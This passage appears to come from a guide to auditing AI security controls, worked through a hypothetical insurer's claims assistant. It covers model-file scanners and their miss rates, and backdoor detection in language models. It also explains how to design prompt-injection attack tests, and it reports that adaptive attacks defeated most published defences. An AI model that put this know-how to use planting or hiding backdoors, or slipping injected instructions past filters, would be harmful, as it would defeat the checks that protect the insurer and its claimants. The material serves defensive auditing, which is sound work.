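For a larger dataset, the auditor has to rely more on knowing who could add to it. If the insurer retrains its filter every month on recent letters from claimants, people outside the company are writing part of the training data. Those letters deserve more attention than examples written by the insurer's staff.

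### The training pipeline

MDS-01 covers the security of the training pipeline, meaning the programs and machines that turn the data into a finished filter. The Alliance's steps include code reviews, interviews, and checks on the training infrastructure and on any pre-trained model the provider uses.

The auditor can start by walking through one release of the filter, asking for the exact dataset, training code, settings and base model that produced it, and the name of the person who approved it. For each stage, the auditor lists the accounts that could have changed the result and tests whether they still need that access. An engineer who can edit the finished file between the attack tests and the release could bypass every earlier check.

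If the auditor re-performs the filter's training with the same inputs, the new file will often differ slightly from the original, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. The auditor can still compare how the two filters classify a fixed set of documents. Close agreement makes a crude substitution unlikely, but it does not rule out a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the set.

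### Scanning model files

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide malicious code in a model file, which runs when someone loads the model, or poison the model's weights. Model-file scanners look for malicious code, so a clean scan is not evidence that the weights are safe.

Most of the published tests concern pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and an attacker can add instructions that do something else.

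MDS-02 requires scanning "at each step of the service lifecycle and at each hand over point". For the filter, that means scanning at least when the insurer downloads the base model, after fine-tuning, and before release. The auditor can look for a scan report at each point for all 14 versions. The Alliance's nine steps also have the auditor verify that the provider uses appropriate tools, but none of them covers how often those tools miss a malicious file.

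Researchers have measured how well scanners detect malicious model files, with very uneven results. *PickleBall* (2025) compared tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. One scanner missed 9 of the malicious files and another missed 40. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran four scanners on the same collection. They also examined 145,000 models on three public sites, found 41 malicious ones, and checked how many the four scanners would have caught. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, tested three of the scanners on 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, some from the *PickleBall* collection.

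| Scanner | Missed of 84 test files | Missed of 41 found online | Missed of 92 test files, leaving out any it could not read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 11% | 71% | 8% |
| PickleScan | 6% | 44% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98% | 20% | 1% |
| ModelAudit | 2% | 7% | Not tested |

Fickling's rate ranges from 1% to 98%, even though the two test collections overlap. It failed on a common kind of archive in Ali and Case's test, while Qin and colleagues got it to read 99% of their files. A scanner's version and setup may therefore matter as much as which scanner is used, so the auditor should record both.

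Scanners can also miss malicious files because they cannot read them. In the test by Qin and colleagues, ModelScan could read only 79% of the files. It gave no warning about roughly one in six malicious files, counting both those it could not read and those it wrongly passed. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that a scanner built into a model-sharing site skipped test files in formats it did not recognise. An insurer that treats "no threats found" as a pass needs to know whether the scanner read the file.

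A scanner with a low miss rate can also raise many false alarms. In the same test, PickleScan missed none of the malicious files it read, but it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. Fickling had a 1% miss rate but flagged 99.5% of the harmless files, so its alerts are almost useless for telling the two apart. Staff may start to dismiss alerts when so many are false, so the auditor should check how they handled a sample of them.

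The rates for the 41 models found online are probably too favourable. Ali and Case found those models with their own tool, which runs a model and monitors its behaviour, so anything the tool missed is not counted. The tool missed 37 of the 84 test files, though 23 of those did only harmless things, such as printing a message. Whether such a file counts as malicious depends partly on the definition.

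The auditor can test the insurer's scanner by running known malicious and harmless files through it on an isolated machine, using the insurer's settings. The auditor should report separate counts of misses, false alarms and files the scanner could not read. A scanner that does well on this test may still miss a determined attacker's file, because the attacker can test it on the free scanners before publishing it.

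### Comparing checksums

MDS-08 requires an organisation to compare checksums of its model files to detect unauthorised changes. A checksum here is a cryptographic hash, the short code that the auditor used earlier to match versions of the filter. SHA-256, a common hashing method, works in three steps.

1. The program divides the file into blocks of 64 bytes, adding some padding at the end.
2. It mixes each block in turn into a running value of 256 bits.
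3. After the last block, it writes out the final value, usually as 64 characters.

A file always gives the same hash, and changing a single parameter gives a completely different one. An attacker has no practical way to build another file with a chosen hash.

To re-perform the control, the auditor copies the filter's file directly from a live server, calculates its hash on a separate computer, and compares it with the hash in the approval record. The auditor should also check that the server last loaded the file after the file last changed, because the server keeps the model in memory and may still be screening invoices with an older version.

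The comparison will not detect a replaced filter if the engineer who replaced it also changed the stored hash in the approval record. Tanveer (2026) similarly points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum downloaded with a malicious model file does not show that the model behaves well. For the base model, the auditor should therefore get the expected hash from the publisher through a separate channel.

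MDS-08 requires at least one comparison a year, depending on risk, and another after any change of hands. That is too infrequent for the filter. If someone replaced the file on a random day, an annual check would take six months on average to reveal it, by which time the altered filter would have screened about 180,000 documents. An attacker who restored the original before the check would go undetected. The insurer also released 14 versions in the year, so a single annual comparison of the live file would cover only one of them.

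Checking at every load is much better, and hashing a file of a few gigabytes usually takes only seconds. The auditor can test such a check by changing one byte in a copy of the filter and confirming that a test server won't start with it.

Periodic checks are still useful because a server that runs for months without restarting never repeats its load check, and a backup may sit unopened until an emergency. The insurer could check the filter at every load and also compare all stored copies each month.

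### Verifying signatures

MDS-09 requires organisations to sign their models. A digital signature protects against someone who can change both the model file and the record of its hash.

1. The signer creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeping the private key secret and distributing the public key.
2. The signer calculates the file's hash and uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash.
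3. The recipient calculates the hash of the file that arrived and uses the public key to check whether the signature fits it.

Someone without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a changed file, even with full control of the server where the insurer stores its filters.

The auditor should get the public key from the people responsible for it, because an attacker who replaced the filter could have left a different key beside it. The auditor then verifies the signature on the running file and tries to load two copies on a test server, one with a changed byte and one validly signed with the auditor's own key. The server should reject both. This is worth testing because software can be set to record a failed check and load the file anyway.

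The specification for MDS-09 requires verification whenever a model changes hands "or is loaded from storage", but the Alliance's audit steps for model providers cover verification only before deployment or distribution. An auditor who followed only those steps could pass a server that reloads the filter after every restart without checking it. Since verifying a signature includes calculating the hash, an insurer that meets the full specification already does much more than the annual comparison in MDS-08.

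A valid signature shows that someone used the private key, but not what that person checked first. If the insurer's release software signs every file automatically, the untested emergency filter from that Saturday would have had a valid signature. The auditor should find out who can use the key and what approval the signing software requires.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, published *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which covers more than the model file. The guidance aims for tamper-proof records of a model's metadata, the information that describes the model. A signed record of the dataset and base model behind each version would make the walkthrough for MDS-01 more reliable, because nobody could change the record afterwards without being noticed.

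Hashes and signatures cannot reveal a problem that existed before they were created. If poisoned examples entered the training data in January and the insurer signed the resulting filter in February, every later signature check would pass.

### Safe file formats

MDS-13 requires secure formats for model files. Safetensors and GGUF, for example, restrict a file to data in a fixed layout, so loading it does not run code from its creator. Pickle files can run such code, and they are still common. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

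The auditor can list every model file the insurer uses, including the base model and the backups, and identify each file's format from its contents, because one file extension can cover several formats. If the insurer's rule is "no pickle files on live servers", a single pickle file on a live server is a deviation.

When a model is available only as a pickle file, the insurer can convert it once on an isolated machine. It can also use a restricted loader, which blocks any instruction that is not on an approved list. Two such loaders blocked all 84 malicious files in the *PickleBall* tests, but they also blocked 20% and 38% of the harmless ones. That would be a serious nuisance for a company that loads hundreds of models, but the insurer loads only one base model, so at worst it would have to find another copy or approve an exception.

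A safe format is a stronger control against malicious code than a scanner, because the scanner's miss rate is uncertain and a safe format makes the insurer less dependent on it. It has no effect on poisoned weights, because converting the file preserves any backdoor in them.

### Bills of materials

STA-09 requires a bill of materials for the service, reviewed at least once a year or after significant changes. For the filter, the bill would list the base model, dataset, training code and software libraries, with a version number and preferably a hash for each.

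The auditor can check the bill of materials in the same way as the inventory of AI components, by comparing it with what is on the live servers and training machines. If a running library is missing from the bill, the insurer could overlook a security flaw in that library. An entry for something that is no longer running suggests that nobody updates the bill. With 14 releases of the filter in a year, a bill reviewed only annually would be out of date most of the time.

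The auditor can also test whether staff are able to use the bill of materials by picking a library with a recently announced flaw and asking the insurer to identify every system that contains the affected version. If the bill is good, staff should be able to answer in minutes.

A complete bill of materials only identifies the components. The entry for a poisoned dataset looks the same as one for a clean dataset, and a hash shows only which copy the insurer used. The entry for the rented model may contain little more than its name and supplier, since the insurer has no file to hash and probably no list of the developer's training data.

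### Searching a finished model for backdoors

A filter with a backdoor can pass all these checks, so the auditor may want to examine its weights directly. Tools for doing this improved in 2025 and 2026, but none can show that a model has no backdoor.

The scanner Microsoft announced in February 2026 relies on three tendencies of backdoored models. They often reproduce fragments of their poisoned training examples when someone prompts them with the special markers of their chat format. A trigger changes how the model distributes its attention across the input, and can make its output much more predictable. Partial versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase. The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them as possible triggers.

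Microsoft tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low rate of false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with a harder kind of backdoor, which made them write insecure code, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

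*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether backdoored models leak their triggers, using a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested free generation rather than Microsoft's whole scanner, but it suggests some backdoors leak very little.

Other researchers look for signs of a trigger in a model's internal calculations. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated inputs with a trigger from other inputs almost perfectly in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the researchers already knew the triggers, which an auditor would not. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that worked nearly as well without that knowledge, on models that researchers had backdoored for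 the purpose. It warns that an attacker might be able to train a backdoor to evade a known probe. Such probes detect a backdoor as it activates, so they may be more useful for monitoring a live system than for approving a model before deployment.

False alarms can make a detector useless for approving models even when it finds most backdoors. Tanveer tested a scanner on 22 models, five of them backdoored. It labelled four of the five "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so no model received a clean result. The insurer would have good reason to investigate a model this scanner labelled "backdoored", but would learn almost nothing from a "suspicious" label.

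For the claims assistant, the auditor could run Microsoft's method on the open-weight base model. The filter may be harder to scan if the insurer rebuilt it to output only a verdict, because it would then be unable to reproduce its training text. For either model, the auditor can test the detector by planting a harmless backdoor in several copies and counting how many the detector misses. The resulting miss rate applies only to backdoors like the planted one.

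### What the auditor can conclude without the training records

The insurer's auditor cannot inspect how the base model or the rented model was trained. The evidence for the two is quite different, because the insurer has the base model's file but not the rented model's.

The auditor can establish that the base model file is the one its publisher released, that its format cannot carry code, and that a named detector with a measured miss rate found no trigger. The publisher's training data remains unknown, and fine-tuning on clean examples may not remove a backdoor already in the model. Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened a backdoor only slowly, and Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

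The auditor can run none of these checks on the rented model. Querying it is a poor substitute, because a three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could take 125 trillion forms. Partial triggers improve the odds somewhat, but ordinary testing would still be very unlikely to hit one by chance.

The auditor should not report either model as "free of backdoors". A more accurate entry for the rented model is: "We found no sign of a backdoor in the queries we sent. We had no access to the weights or training data, and our queries could not rule one out." As with any other gap, the entry should also name the controls that would limit the damage from a backdoor, such as the £500 cap on each payment.

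## Designing a test of how a model resists attack

After identifying which filter is running, the auditor attacks it. One series of attacks can supply evidence for five AICM objectives: Input Validation (AIS-09), Output Validation (AIS-10), Prompt Differentiation (AIS-15), Adversarial Attack Analysis (MDS-06) and model hardening (MDS-07). The audit steps don't specify an attack budget or pass mark, so the insurer and the auditor have to agree on a test plan.

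The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a UK guide from February 2025, recommends that an organisation take five steps: state what its safeguards must prevent, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute wrote these steps for developers of the most capable models, who worry mainly about users extracting dangerous help. The steps also apply to the insurer, even though its attacker may be a garage that never opens the assistant.

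The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in 2026. The guidance builds on NIST's AI 800-2 and covers defining the objective, keeping results comparable and keeping logs. An auditor still has to decide how to apply it to the system being tested, and should write those decisions down before the first attack.

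| Decision | Choice for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Harm | A payment that breaks the insurer's rules, caused by an outsider's text |
| Success | The payment appears in the records of the dummy account |
| Attack budget | 500 submissions and 40 hours for each attacker, with the filter's weights |
| Attackers | Attack software and three outside specialists |
| Pass mark for attacks | At most 1% of attempts succeed, with 95% confidence |
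| Pass mark for usefulness | The filter blocks at most 1% of ordinary documents |

The numbers are judgements about an assistant that makes small payments. They come from no standard.

### Stating the harm and defining success

A test result applies only to the harm that the attackers tried to cause. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that defeating one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. An auditor who tested only one of those categories would badly misjudge the other. For the claims assistant, leaking a claimant's medical details and paying a false claim are different harms, so each needs its own attacks and pass mark.

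Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, recommend specifying what counts as success, which attack goals the test represents, and the conditions attackers work under. If researchers choose the goals badly, a high success rate is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published study whose 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the study's ten prompts about political activities, they found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied.

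The insurer's test could go wrong in the same way. If the assistant would have paid a claim anyway, a payment after the auditor adds a hidden instruction doesn't show that the instruction worked. The auditor should therefore build each attack on a claim that the rules forbid the assistant to pay, send the claim first without the hidden instruction, and discard the claim if the assistant pays it.

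The plan must also define what the success rate is a percentage of. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked. For the older method, they generated one response per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time, so the comparison is poor evidence about which method is better. The auditor of the claims assistant should report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of forbidden claims that the assistant pays at least once, along with the number of attempts allowed for each claim.

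### Fixing the attack budget

The budget should match or exceed what a real attacker would have. A policyholder who submitted 500 invoices would attract attention, but a group with many policies might submit that many over a year. The plan counts only submissions to the assistant. Testers can rehearse with the filter's weights as often as they like within the 40 hours, because real attackers can rehearse on the public base model with no time limit.

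*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed design for such a test. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this design, testers may rephrase a harmful request, split it into parts, use other AI models, and buy working attacks on black markets if real attackers could. Testers should also know at least as much about the safeguards as real attackers would.

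Giving testers the filter's own weights makes the test harsher than a real attack, since an outsider normally has only the base model. If the filter fails, the auditor should check whether the attack also works when testers prepare it on the base model alone, because the insurer needs to know whether the problem is immediate or depends on someone stealing the filter's weights.

Time can be a better measure of difficulty than the number of attempts, because a specialist may spend a day preparing one invoice. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives the time that the institute's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules. Clymer and colleagues record how many harmful requests each tester has completed after a given amount of work. The resulting curve shows whether a defence fails slowly or fails completely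 once somebody finds the right trick.

Their design suits harms that take an attacker weeks of repeated help to cause, because the developer then has time to respond. They warn that the argument is harder to make when a few requests can do serious damage. A single success is enough to get a false insurance claim paid, so the time to the first payment matters most here.

### Setting the pass mark and the number of attempts

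The insurer can derive a pass mark from the losses it would accept. Suppose it expects 2,000 doctored documents a year and would accept losing £10,000 to them. Each document that succeeds costs it at most £500, so it could accept 20 successes, or 1% of attempts.

If the auditor makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the formula for a clean audit sample gives an upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

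This just meets the pass mark. But an attacker makes many attempts and needs only one of them to work. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^500 ≈ 99%.

On average the attacker would collect five payments, worth up to £2,500. The insurer might accept that as a business loss, but a hospital whose system could release patients' medical histories could not accept a 99% chance that a persistent attacker would succeed.

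To keep the chance of any success in 500 tries below 5%, the success rate p must satisfy (1 − p)^500 ≥ 0.95. The highest acceptable rate is then about 0.01%, or one success in 9,750 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the auditor needs n attempts without a success, where

n = 500 × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 29,200.

The requirement grows in proportion to the attacker's budget.

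| Attempts the attacker can make | Attempts without a success that the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 10 | 584 |
| 100 | 5,840 |
| 500 | 29,200 |

Software could send 29,200 invoices in about 41 hours at five seconds each. People writing each attack by hand could not come close.

A test should also give a good filter a reasonable chance of passing. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of what the insurer allows, would get through 300 attempts without a failure only 55% of the time, and a single failure would raise the upper limit to 1.6%. With 1,000 attempts, the auditor could allow up to four failures and still put the upper limit below 1%. The same filter would then pass about 95% of the time.

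The auditor and the insurer should fix the number of attempts in advance. If the auditor could stop whenever the results looked good, or the insurer could ask for another 300 attempts after a failure, the stated confidence of 95% would be wrong.

A good filter can still produce a result that misses the pass mark. If one of 300 attempts succeeds, the best estimate of the attack success rate is 0.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%. The auditor should report both numbers and say that the test did not show that the filter met the pass mark. If 20 of 300 attempts succeed, the auditor can report that the filter failed.

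### Why the attempts are not independent

The figure of 29,200 assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This isn't true of adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after seeing how the defence responds. Suppose the assistant replies to a doctored invoice that it cannot follow instructions found in documents. The attacker now knows that the text got past the filter and can concentrate on the model, so the 200th invoice will probably be better than the first. Once an invoice works, the attacker can change the name and the amount and use it again, with a much better than 1% chance of success.

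Attempts in the auditor's test are often related too. If the auditor sent 30 wordings ten times each to make the 300 attempts, and success depends mainly on the wording, the test provides about as much evidence as 30 unrelated attempts. The upper limit is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

Two assistants with the same average failure rate can have very different weaknesses. For example, two assistants might each pay an attacker on 1% of attempts. The first has a 1% chance of paying on any wording, while the second always pays on one wording in a hundred and never on the others. If an attacker picks one wording at random and sends it 500 times, the chance of at least one payment is 99% with the first assistant and 1% with the second. But an attacker who searches for a wording that works on the second assistant will eventually find one, and can then use it to get a payment every time.

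Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they varied the settings that control how random Llama 2 models' answers are. Under most settings, about 20% of harmful requests succeeded on a single try. When each request was tried 49 times, more requests succeeded at least once under the more random settings, because many that otherwise had almost no chance of success now had a small one. An auditor should therefore test with the settings that the live system uses, and send some attacks repeatedly.

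The average success rate also depends on the mix of attacks. For input validation, the Cloud Security Alliance's list includes manipulated logic, injected code, and attacks that mix languages or use images. If the auditor divides 300 attempts equally among six types and none succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate for each type is 5.8%. The limit for each type matters because a real attacker would concentrate on the type the model resists least.

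One solution is to count whole campaigns instead of attempts. If 59 attackers each made 500 attempts and none succeeded, the upper limit on the share of such attackers who would succeed is about 5%. That takes 29,500 attempts, almost as many as before, but the attackers can learn from their own failures. The calculation requires only that the attackers work separately and resemble those the insurer will face.

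Few organisations could pay for 59 skilled campaigns. If three specialists tried and failed, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 63%, which provides almost no statistical assurance. The auditor should report their work as they would a penetration test, by describing what the specialists tried, what access they had and how long they spent, rather than giving a failure rate.

### Choosing the attackers and running the test

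Attackers who have no reason to succeed may give up early. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them a flat wage plus a bonus for success, and drop those who do much worse than the others. The contractors should not own shares in the company or gain from the product's release. The insurer's engineers would make poor testers for the same reason, although they can explain the system to the attackers. The auditor's fee should not depend on the result either.

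The auditor should run the test on a copy of the assistant whose filter doesn't change during the test. If the insurer corrected the filter halfway through, the results would come from two different systems. For each attempt, the auditor should save the full input, the filter's verdict, the model's output, any call to the payment tool and the time.

Good records matter because the test may not be repeatable. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) warns that an attack success rate is specific to a session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. The insurer cannot prevent changes to the rented model, so the auditor could send the same 50 invoices on the first and last days. A large difference in the results would suggest that the model had changed during the test, though similar results would not prove that it had stayed the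 same.

Evaluators also have to decide how much to publish. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding details that would help attackers. Under this approach, the insurer's customers could read how many invoices the auditor sent and what kinds of attack they contained, but not the wording of the attacks that worked.

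### Correcting for mistakes in scoring

The auditor can score some results exactly, such as whether the filter blocked an invoice or whether a payment appeared in the dummy account. To detect other harms, someone has to read the assistant's answer. For example, a letter summary might reveal enough about another claimant to identify them without giving a name.

With thousands of answers to read, evaluators often use an automated judge, usually another language model. The judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves unflagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from 1978 that corrects for both:

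true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge catches 80% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures, so its specificity is 99%. If it flags 2% of the answers, the corrected rate is

(0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.79 ≈ 1.3%.

In a test with 2,000 answers, the judge would flag 40. About 20 of those would be successful attacks and 20 would be false alarms, and the judge would miss about five more successful attacks. Half the flags would be false alarms because attacks rarely succeed, so the 1% false alarm rate applies to nearly every answer.

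To measure these error rates, the auditor needs answers that people have also scored. Two people could label each answer without seeing the judge's verdict and settle disagreements by a written rule. A random sample would contain very few successful attacks, so the auditor would need to add some, for instance by attacking a copy of the assistant without its defences. The added attacks should resemble the successful ones in the main test, because a judge may detect blatant leaks more reliably than subtle ones.

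Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten answers of each kind, then using the results to decide where more labels would reduce the uncertainty most. When successful attacks are rare, most of the extra labels should go to failed attacks, because uncertainty about the false alarm rate has the largest effect. The corrected rate can still be imprecise. If people labelled 500 failures and 100 successes in this example, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 2.6%, which is too wide to determine whether the assistant meets a pass mark of 1%.

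Having people read all 40 flagged answers would take less work and would remove the false alarms. They would also need to check a sample of the 1,960 unflagged answers for missed successes. If they found none in a sample of 300, there could still be about 18 among the 1,960.

The judge's error rates may also differ from one system to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, which is the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0. When the score is low, small errors in measuring sensitivity or specificity produce large errors in the corrected rate.

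In Fiedler's case study, a model from Mistral judged answers to biology questions. It scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Fiedler also showed that correcting both models' results with the same error rates could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

The insurer could make the same mistake when comparing the assistant before and after hardening. If hardening makes the replies longer or more cautious, the judge may misread them more often, and the measured attack rate could change even if the true rate has not. The auditor should therefore check the judge on replies from both versions and report the judge's quality for each version, with the uncertainty, as Fiedler recommends.

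### Measuring whether the assistant is still useful

The auditor also needs to send ordinary documents through the same filter and count how many it blocks, because a filter that blocked every document would pass any attack test. The assistant receives 1,000 documents a day, so blocking 1% would mean ten delayed claims or extra staff checks every day.

Some of the ordinary documents should look like attacks. A claimant might write "please ignore my previous letter", and a garage might print "approve for immediate payment" on every invoice. A filter that reacts to such phrases could do well on plain invoices but block many genuine letters. The auditor should report the results for these documents separately, because including many of them in the overall figure would overstate how often the filter blocks genuine documents in normal use.

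Many filters score each document, and the organisation chooses the score at which the filter blocks it. The following invented results show why the attack rate and the usefulness measure should be considered together.

| Filter setting | Attacks that get through | Ordinary documents blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Medium | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Strict | 0.1% | 7.0% |

Only the medium setting meets both of the insurer's pass marks, assuming the tests are large enough to make the percentages reliable. The auditor must use the same setting for the attack test and the usefulness test. Otherwise the insurer could pass the attack test with the strict filter and the usefulness test with the lenient one.

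The Cloud Security Alliance gives little guidance on testing how a model resists attack. For security metrics (AIS-03), it offers "prompt rejection rates" as an example for application providers. A rejection rate of 5% might mean that the filter blocked many attacks or that it blocked legitimate prompts. The auditor can tell which only by checking the rejected prompts.

Other defences can also make the assistant less useful. A hardened assistant might read every genuine invoice but refer half of them to staff. The auditor should give the complete assistant a set of valid claims and compare how many it settles with and without its defences.

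### Testing the layers separately and together

To succeed, a doctored invoice has to get past the filter, make the model request a payment, and pass any check on that request. Testing each layer separately shows the insurer where to improve, but multiplying the results can give the wrong rate for the whole system. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 doctored invoices to the filter and then sends all of them to the model with the filter off.

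| | Model resists | Model follows the hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks the invoice | 870 | 30 |
| Filter lets the invoice through | 80 | 20 |

The filter misses 10% of the attacks and the model follows 5%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.5%, but 20 invoices defeat both layers, so the actual combined rate for this set is 2%. The layers share a weakness. Both might stop crude commands, for example, but fail on polite requests in the style of a real invoice. With the same separate results, the combined rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 5%.

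The auditor should also let testers attack the complete assistant. A tester who sees only the filter may produce gibberish that gets through but has no effect on the model, while one facing both layers would look for text that defeats them together. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, Singapore's AI safety institute advises testing whole systems in realistic environments and measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it. For the claims assistant, this means recording whether the filter, the model or the payment limit stopped each attack.

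Output checks are easier to test directly. The Cloud Security Alliance's risks under AIS-10 include "excessive agency", where an AI system takes harmful actions by itself. The auditor can write a harmful request by hand, such as a payment to an account that doesn't belong to the claimant, and send it to the check as if the model had produced it. This tests what would happen if an attacker had defeated the model, and the auditor doesn't have to find an attack that works. If the insurer's £500 limit is the only check between the model and the payment tool, the auditor should report that no further check would stop wrongful payments below £500.

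Some defences would make the rest of the test impractical if left on. If the insurer suspended each tester after three suspicious invoices, the testers would spend their 40 hours opening new policies. Clymer and colleagues turn account bans off in the main test, but tell testers when the system would have banned them and add time to their scores. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and experts adjust that time to account for illegal methods the team cannot use.

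The auditor can test hardening by sending the same attacks to the filter before and after the change, then adding new attacks the engineers have never seen. If the attack success rate fell from 8% to 1% on the old attacks but did not fall on the new ones, that would suggest the training had taught the filter only particular wordings. The auditor can use the threat analysis under MDS-06 to help choose the new attacks. If the testers succeed with a type of attack that the analysis omitted, that is evidence of a weakness in both the analysis and the filter.

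### Choosing among testing methods

The AI Security Institute lists several kinds of evidence, including attacks by people, automated attacks and tests on existing datasets. It also recommends using third parties, such as bounty platforms, to gather or assess the evidence. Companies use these platforms to pay outsiders who find weaknesses.

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
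| Fixed test set | Low once someone has written it | High, though a model's answers may vary | Known attacks only |
| Automated attacks | Moderate, mainly computing and set-up | Fairly high with the same software and settings | Many variations on the methods in the software |
| Expert red team | High, because specialists need days or weeks | Low, because results depend on the people | New ideas and attacks with several steps, but few attempts |
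| Public bounty | Uncertain, because it depends on the prizes and the number of reports to check | Very low, because the participants change | The widest range of ideas, with uneven effort |

A fixed test set makes it easiest to compare this year's filter with last year's. It becomes less useful when engineers train the filter on it, so the auditor should keep part of it secret and replace some attacks each year. Attack software can make the thousands of attempts needed for the statistics, but if none succeed, the result applies only to the methods the software uses. An expert might notice that accident descriptions reach the model in the same part of the request as the insurer's instructions, a weakness that software aimed at invoices would miss.

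The number of findings is a poor way to compare testing methods. The AI Security Institute reports that an exercise with the company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, while its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens. One general way to defeat a model's safeguards may be more serious than thousands of variations on a single trick. A bounty that produces no reports is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that nobody tried, so the organiser should ask participants to record failed attempts and hours spent.

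For the claims assistant, the insurer could run the fixed test set before every release and the automated attacks before major changes. The three specialists could spend their time on attack routes and combinations that the software does not cover. A public bounty would be harder to justify because the insurer would have to build a public copy of an assistant that few outsiders have reason to study.

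The AI Security Institute reports that the French institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators with limited resources to decide first which results would change the next step, and to start with light tests. If the software gets a forbidden payment on the first afternoon, the insurer should fix that weakness before paying specialists to look for more.

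## What attack tests have shown about model safeguards

Published attack tests can help the auditor judge how far to trust a safeguard's advertised results. In 2025 and 2026, researchers attacked many of the controls that a company like the insurer might buy or build, including input filters and models trained to ignore instructions in documents. Attackers who could adapt got past nearly all of them, although the best safeguards now take far more work to defeat than earlier ones.

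### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested with fixed sets of known attacks or weak attack software. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attack to each defence, using the method they thought most likely to beat it. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

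The prompt injection tests mainly used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out simulated office and travel tasks while reading text that an attacker has altered. The search software had up to 800 attempts at each scenario. The table shows some of the results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
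|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares the actions) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but an agent using it completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks. When the search succeeded, it took a median of 46 attempts with PIGuard and 13 with no defence. Both medians are far below the 500 submissions in the insurer's test plan.

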